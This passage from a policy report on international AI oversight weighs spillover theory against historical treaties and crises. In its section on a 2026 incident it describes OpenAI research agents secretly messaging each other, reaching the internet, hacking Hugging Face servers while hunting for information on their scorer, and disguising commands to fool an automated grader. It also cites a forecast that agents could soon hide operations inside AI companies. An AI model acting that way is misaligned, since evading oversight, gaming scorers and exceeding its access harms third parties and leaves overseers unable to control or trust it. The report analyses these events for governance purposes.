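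Some deep agreements also lacked formal penalties. Downs and colleagues discount the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic weapons, arguing that the Soviet political system was disappearing. This explanation is less convincing for the intermediate-range treaty, which the American and Soviet governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

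On this argument, cooperation can deepen provided that penalties grow with the demands. When world trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also lost the power to block rulings against themselves. Rules on oil pollution from tankers changed in a similar way. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. A ship without the right certificate could lose about $20,000 for each day it was detained, and compliance became almost perfect. This is encouraging for chip monitoring, since chips, like ballast tanks, are easier to check than conduct, but the ballast rule worked because ports could turn ships away.

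A modest body can even make stronger action less likely if governments use it as an excuse. A minister who faces calls for inspections can point to the scientific panel and say that the problem is already being dealt with. Downs and colleagues describe a plan to protect the Mediterranean that won general agreement by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping; pollution then increased. More broadly, *Getting to Results* (Greenspan Bell, 2014) recounts that several reviews of environmental agreements raised fundamental doubts about the model diplomats had followed since the 1972 Stockholm conference. It is hard to prove that a weak agreement displaced a stronger one, though, because the alternative may have been no agreement.

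### Ozone, from 1985 to 1987

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to research, monitoring and information exchange, but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of destroying ozone. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

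The early cooperation helped make this rule possible. Scientists from many countries produced a joint assessment in 1986, and negotiators used a common scale of how much ozone each chemical destroys, which let them set one limit for a group of chemicals and leave each country to decide which to cut first. Delegates at the Vienna meeting had also asked for further talks on a protocol, so diplomats already had a forum for negotiating one.

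They needed much more than this. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which alarmed the public. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits. The United States pressed for strong controls, and Congress considered trade restrictions against countries that refused. The Protocol barred members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out.

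Ozone is the best of the three cases for the claim that modest functions lead to intrusive ones. Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol as a shallow agreement, partly because most of the reductions in emissions came before it was ratified. That may be right about the original targets, but the members later went further. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. If members cannot reach consensus, a large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds those who voted against it. However, the falling cost of substitutes made each step easier.

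Even so, the ozone agreements never put international inspectors in chemical plants. Governments report their own figures, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air from outside the country. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air measurements could not reveal a secret AI training run in the same way.

### Seismology, from 1976 to 1996

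In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect underground nuclear explosions by sharing earthquake data. The group had no mandate to negotiate a test ban. It designed a network of stations, agreed on data formats and ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

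The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and its monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work. The experts had learned which stations worked, how quickly data could travel and how well analysts could tell an explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from rival countries had also worked together for nearly twenty years. If the negotiators had started from nothing in 1994, they would probably have needed several more years to design a system that both nuclear and non-nuclear states trusted.

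But the experts' progress does not explain the timing of the negotiations. The Soviet Union became much more open about seismic data in the mid-1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1986 it let American scientists place instruments near its main test site. The Cold War then ended, and Moscow and Washington stopped testing. In 1995 the nuclear powers promised to finish a treaty by the following year, as part of a deal to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

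The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, India has never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations operate anyway, mostly from a distance, and have detected North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but these cannot begin until it takes effect, so after thirty years governments still have no right under it to send inspectors.

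### Climate, from 1988 to 2015

The United Nations' environment and weather agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its first assessment, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992. The panel also developed methods for counting national emissions and comparing greenhouse gases, which made numerical targets possible.

Governments used those methods in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for industrial countries. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, though both had scientific advice and common methods of measurement.

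The Paris Agreement of 2015 required less of each state, and far more states joined. Every member must submit a target and report on its progress, but it chooses the target and has no legal duty to meet it. A joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014 also helped bring states in, as did cheaper wind and solar power. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* treats flexibility as the climate regime's most important feature and asks whether uncertainty produced it. If it did, Paris fits the pathway that Abbott and Snidal describe, since governments are supposed to set more ambitious targets every five years as they learn. Paris also fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that agreements with many members tend to be shallow.

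Climate science contributed first to a strong rule that important states refused, and then to a weaker one, the Paris Agreement, that most states accepted. The United States has since left that agreement too.

In all three cases, the early function helped governments define what a later agreement would require. None of the expert bodies removed the main reason for refusing an agreement. Where that reason changed, it was because substitutes became cheaper or relations between rivals improved. All three cases ended in a treaty, so relying on them alone would overstate the success of early functions. Experts working under the Biological Weapons Convention examined 21 possible ways to verify compliance in 1992 and 1993, but the United States still rejected the protocol that followed.

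### The direction of the AI record since 2023

The table lists the main international steps from the Bletchley summit to November 2026. "Up" means a state hosting a frontier developer accepted a function with a higher cost to its sovereignty than before.

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley back a shared scientific report | Up, from almost nothing |
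| April to November 2024 | Britain and the United States agree to test models together, then test an unreleased one | Up |
| May to November 2024 | AI safety institutes form a network and run their first joint exercise | Sideways |
| February 2025 | The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration | Back, although the text created no intrusive function |
| August 2025 | The UN creates a second scientific assessment | Sideways |
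| December 2025 | The network of institutes drops "safety" from its name and concentrates on measurement | Sideways |
| February 2026 | The United States declines to back the International AI Safety Report and votes against the UN panel's members | Back |
| September 2026 | The United States and China announce an incident channel | Sideways in cost, but new for these two |
| September to October 2026 | The White House reportedly asks developers to withhold models from Britain, which later says its access will continue | Back, then apparently restored |
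| September to November 2026 | Political leaders issue three declarations | Sideways |

Both clear steps toward more intrusive functions came in the first thirteen months. Since then, governments have mostly added bodies and texts with a low sovereignty cost, which closely matches Schmitter's "spill-around". This pattern began before Bletchley. Scholefield and colleagues list international initiatives from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to a Council of Europe treaty of 2024, and note that many efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems.

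The order of events also fits spillover poorly. Britain and the United States agreed to joint testing a month before governments agreed to form the network, and they first tested an unreleased model in the same month as the network's pilot exercise. Joint testing, the more intrusive function, therefore didn't grow out of several years of work on shared methods. The two governments could start early because they were already close intelligence allies. The incident channel didn't grow out of the network either, since China has never belonged to it.

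Oversight became more intrusive in this period mostly because national governments used their own powers, as the United States did with its export directive and its audits of chips abroad. These steps may make international oversight easier by showing that the tools work. They may also make it harder, because a government that can monitor foreign chips by itself has less reason to accept a system that would monitor its own chips.

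Three years is too little time to reject the spillover argument. The seismologists worked for almost two decades before the negotiations that used their results. The ozone case was much faster, but its negotiators faced a visible danger, and industry was developing substitutes. If AI oversight follows the slower example, modest functions could eventually lead to intrusive ones, but too late for the models that first worried governments.

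### Observations that would separate the two theories

Many likely events, such as another joint exercise, another declaration or continued compliance with existing promises, would not show whether governments are moving towards deeper commitments or will stop at modest ones. Downs points out that neither side gains by breaking an agreement to report nuclear accidents. The same might be true of a routine exchange of AI incident reports, in which case compliance would be little evidence that the same governments would keep a limit on training.

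A better test is what a government does when a modest commitment becomes expensive. Suppose the network's shared tests found a dangerous ability in the leading American model, and Washington delayed the release as a result, at some commercial cost. That would be good evidence that joint measurement had changed what the United States was willing to accept. If Washington instead disputed the method or left the network, that would support Downs and colleagues' argument.

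The dispute over British access was a small test of this kind. The reported hold on new models fits the shallow-agreement argument, but its apparent reversal within weeks does not. Close working ties may explain the reversal, but so may the general importance of the alliance. A legal guarantee of access would be stronger evidence for spillover, especially if Washington granted it without an unrelated concession in return.

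Another test is whether Beijing or Washington uses the incident channel to report a serious failure that its rival had no way to discover. Doing so would put the reporting state at a real disadvantage for the sake of the arrangement. The reports may be secret, so outsiders might learn of this only years later.

It will also matter whether the next intrusive step comes with penalties. Downs and colleagues would expect governments to accept inspections or limits on training only if violators could lose something valuable, such as their supply of chips. Supporters of spillover could accept that penalties help, but they would expect officials who already trust each other to deepen their cooperation somewhat before any penalty exists. If Britain and the United States recognised each other's test results without a trade threat, that would be evidence for spillover.

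The UN panel may show whether governments use a modest body as an excuse to avoid stronger oversight. If UN members let the panel ask companies for unpublished evidence, they would be giving an existing body more authority, which Schmitter calls build-up. If they leave its powers unchanged and cite its work as a reason to reject a verification body, the panel will have become a substitute for stronger oversight. A government that makes this argument may have opposed verification all along, so its earlier position matters too. The strongest evidence would come from a government that called for a new institution in September 2026 and later decided that the panel was enough.

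## Whether a major crisis would make states accept intrusive oversight

Governments that refuse intrusive oversight in ordinary times might accept it after a disaster. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", since the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. But it also notes that governments still struggle to act on climate change, even though scientists largely agree on the danger.

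People who work on AI governance often hope that a "warning shot", an event that reveals a much larger danger without itself causing a global catastrophe, would make states accept intrusive oversight. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which governments manage to shut down a dangerous AI system, and the shock leads the United States and China to restrict the size of new training runs. They present this as plausible, not as a forecast. Four earlier crises show what states have agreed to after a shock and what they still refused.

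### Four crises and their agreements

| Crisis | Delay | What states accepted | What they still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | About eight months to the hotline and nine to the partial test ban | A direct line between leaders; a ban on tests that outsiders could detect | Enough inspections to verify a ban on underground tests |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Five months | A duty to notify other states of nuclear accidents | Compulsory safety inspections of reactors |
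| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, found in 1991 | Six years | Wider access for nuclear inspectors, in states that chose to allow it | A universal duty to allow it |
| COVID-19, from January 2020 | Over four years to the amended health rules and over five to the pandemic agreement | More duties to prepare and cooperate | Power for the WHO to enter outbreak sites or direct governments |

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed terms. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline between them the following June, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

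The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty because they could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It had once asked for 20 visits a year and came down to seven, while Khrushchev offered two or three and later withdrew the offer. The two sides had also not settled how large an area the inspectors could search. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Khrushchev had agreed to let UN inspectors watch the missiles leave Cuba, but Fidel Castro would not admit them, so American ships and aircraft counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet vessels.

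The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification and another on emergency assistance. Neither gives anyone the right to inspect a reactor, and states can decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A binding convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994 and relies on national reports that members review together.

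After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its weapons sites. Inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors already visited about twice a year. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look beyond declared material. This is the only one of the four crises after which states accepted a clearly more intrusive function. Iraq had to accept much stricter terms, with inspectors free to go anywhere, but only because it had lost a war.

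COVID-19 produced weaker results. In May 2021 an independent panel set up by the WHO at its members' request recommended giving the organisation's experts access to outbreak sites at short notice. Governments did not adopt the recommendation. They amended the health regulations in June 2024, adding a higher level of alarm for pandemics, and adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025. The agreement explicitly denies the WHO any authority to direct national laws or to require lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, stayed out of the agreement and rejected the amendments.

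### What decided the outcome

In these cases, more severe crises did not consistently lead states to accept more oversight. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, and about two years later governments gave the WHO the right to act on unofficial reports of an outbreak. COVID-19 killed millions, but governments took twice as long to agree on amendments, which gave the WHO no comparable new right. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international nuclear event scale, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan, according to *When have warning shots led to international…*, a comparison of past crises in the newsletter The Option Space.

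A crisis seems to matter more when its harm crosses borders. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation. The United States reformed its own regulation, while other governments mostly sent observers and reviewed their own plants. Chernobyl's fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, so other states had a strong claim to earlier notice.

States also tended to accept oversight functions that would have addressed the failure they had just seen. After slow messages hampered diplomacy in the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers set up a hotline, and after the Soviet Union stayed silent about Chernobyl, states accepted a duty to notify others of nuclear accidents. In Iraq, inspectors had been on the site but had no right to look in the next building, so supporters of wider access could show what it would have revealed. Supporters of inspections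 for underground tests could draw no comparable argument from the Cuban crisis.

Blame for a crisis affects which state would have to admit inspectors. In 1991 it fell on Iraq, which had been defeated and had broken its promises, and the nuclear powers could support stricter inspection knowing that it would mostly apply to others. After COVID-19, many people blamed China, but investigators could not establish whether the virus had come from animals or from a laboratory. The Option Space describes this uncertainty as a notable barrier to the kind of quick technical cooperation that followed Chernobyl. China would also have seen a right to enter outbreak sites as a measure against it.

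Finally, negotiators move faster with a worked-out proposal. The IAEA had issued guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, and its staff could draft a treaty that both Cold War blocs trusted. By contrast, the agency had to develop and test new methods after Iraq, and health ministers did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021. But a ready proposal helps only if states can tolerate what it requires. Diplomats began discussing inspections for a test ban in 1958 but abandoned them after five years of preparation.

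These explanations rest on very few cases, and it is easy to explain an outcome after the fact. The Option Space calls its list of conditions a rough map, not a predictive model. The cases do suggest that a crisis quickly produces a duty to share information, while a duty to give inspectors access takes years and falls mainly on weak or disgraced states.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are a small test of this pattern. In May and June, OpenAI was training a research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work alone and offline found ways to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet through it. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of that server in early July did not know agents had been using it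 to exchange messages. After engineers rebuilt the server, the company resumed its tests of hacking ability.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. They had already found a way to cheat, but their messages show they expected the automated scorer to check their method as well as their answer. Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. But OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

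Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then gave outsiders unusual access. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that, to find the root causes, independent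 researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. No foreign government is publicly known to have had that much access. An international body that could only receive accident reports would struggle to find out why the accidents happened.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but people disagree about what it was a warning of. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) calls it a foreseeable failure of governance, because the company chose the task and ran its models with reduced safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to words such as "rogue", which she says confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing the task it was given (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented'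 Autonomous Cyber Attack*). If one company was careless, national law can deal with it, but the case for international oversight is stronger if any developer's agents might soon do the same, as OpenAI expects.

### What governments did in the following months

Based on the four historical cases, we would expect a modest response. American AI agents had attacked an American company. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, AP, 2026) lists several later discoveries, most of which also concerned American websites. The harm abroad was slight. The timeline reports that agents had opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, and that the research group Transluce found what looked like failed attempts to hack Canada's national archive but could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

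Foreign access would probably not have prevented the attack either. The British institute tests models before their release, but OpenAI never planned to release this one. Chip monitoring would have shown only a declared company using its declared chips. To stop the attack, someone would have had to read the agents' messages as they appeared and recognize their importance, which OpenAI's own staff had missed.

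Governments did take some steps towards sharing. The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in September, and the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to explore a new institution. On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework and China for emergency response mechanisms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for verification and international reporting of serious incidents. The United States opposed a global regulator and urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions.

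American authorities meanwhile tightened their own control. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California opened an investigation and issued its own subpoena on 30 September. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it. In September the White House also reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers, but later dropped the request. In October its task force told developers to report security incidents, but did not require them to inform foreign governments.

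Even the victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026), published by a conservative American outlet. Hugging Face was a company under the same government as its attacker, unlike Sweden, which was a neighbouring state when it demanded an explanation over Chernobyl in 1986.

By late November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the most intrusive measure the US and Chinese governments had accepted was a notification channel with unpublished terms. States also agreed on a notification system after Chernobyl, but through a binding convention. It is unclear how much the attack contributed to the new channel, since the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. The attack also killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of what states would do after a disaster.

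### How a worse crisis could change the calculation

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the hopeful case that governments should find more forms of cooperation worthwhile as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. It cites the expert warnings of 2023, which preceded the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes. But that sequence of events led mostly to functions that require states to give up little sovereignty. A more severe shock would have to change what governments think of the intrusive ones.

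In the earlier example, a government that expected to win the race should accept mutual limits only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 22%. A crisis that raised its estimate from 10% to 25% would therefore be enough if nothing else changed. But a crisis in which AI agents shut down a country's power grid would also show what the winner of the race could do to everyone else. Suppose the government now values winning at 200 instead of 150, and still values losing at 40 and the limits at 100. With the same 80% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, racing is worth:

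0.75 × (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40) = 126

The state should then keep racing, even though it now thinks AI is much more dangerous. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate why fear alone may not lead to restraint, because the crisis has to raise the perceived danger by more than it raises the perceived value of winning.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made leading in rocketry more valuable. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes it as the warning shot that set off the space race, because Americans inferred that a country able to launch a satellite might soon launch nuclear warheads. Within ten months, Congress passed the law that created NASA. Cooperation was still possible, and Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests. But the first test ban took until 1963,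 whereas rockets received funding within a year of the launch.

A government can also respond to a crisis with secrecy. The American atomic energy law of 1946 put nuclear research under state control and stopped the US from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. If an AI disaster led the US government to take over the country's frontier laboratories, their models would become state secrets, and foreign testers would lose the access that companies now grant voluntarily. Nationalisation might make the laboratories safer, but it would also make every outsider's visit a matter of military security.

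### What the scenario exercises tried

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which the American research organisation rehearsed some of these choices with officials and experts. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, which removed the government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

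Participants spent much of their time considering when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. They also had to decide whether to act against a company that the state had publicly funded, which would have meant admitting the state's own failure. This is a serious obstacle to intrusive oversight after a crisis, because a government that has invested in its leading developer has a reason to describe the event as crime or bad luck, and foreign investigators would make that account harder to defend.

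In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND asks participants to play senior US national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a full-day exercise CIGI held in spring 2025 with the office that supports Canada's cabinet. Each exercise is designed to help one government prepare, so it can show whether officials would propose inspections but not whether a rival would accept them.

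The game Intelligence Rising comes closer, because its players act for competing governments and companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These findings are the facilitators' judgements about recurring patterns, not estimates of how often a crisis leads to a treaty. Players also know that their decisions have no real political or military consequences.

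### Whether the crisis would come in time

Some writers doubt that any warning would be enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines possible pandemics caused by AI, military accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no event will bring an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recalls that people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When models later did both in laboratories, the public showed little concern. The Hugging Face attack drew a much stronger reaction, with subpoenas, a Security Council meeting and paused training, so the claim that nobody responds to warnings now looks too strong.

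Cotra's worry is harder to answer. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents had disguised commands. They were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Future agents might try harder, and Cotra expects that within about six months they could be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. She is not sure that another warning this clear will come before it is too late. The forecast is her personal opinion, and an agent that can hide for a week may still fail to hide for a year. But if she is right, governments could face a crisis that they cannot investigate, or discover one only after losing control.

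A severe crisis might also come before the tools for oversight are ready. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that states can act faster in an emergency if they have off-the-shelf options, though whether they use them still depends on political will. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, want lawyers to start preparing such options urgently. For AI, incident notification and declarations of chips are nearly ready. Ansari estimates that records kept inside the chips will take six to eight years or more. Until then, governments could not verify a limit on training without seeing much of each other's work.

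Governments frightened by a major crisis might find it easier to verify a complete shutdown of the largest data centres than a limit on what they train. Satellites and power readings can show that a large site has shut down, without anyone having to examine a model or trust a foreign chip. But a shutdown would also stop the other services that run there, so governments would probably maintain one only for a short emergency.
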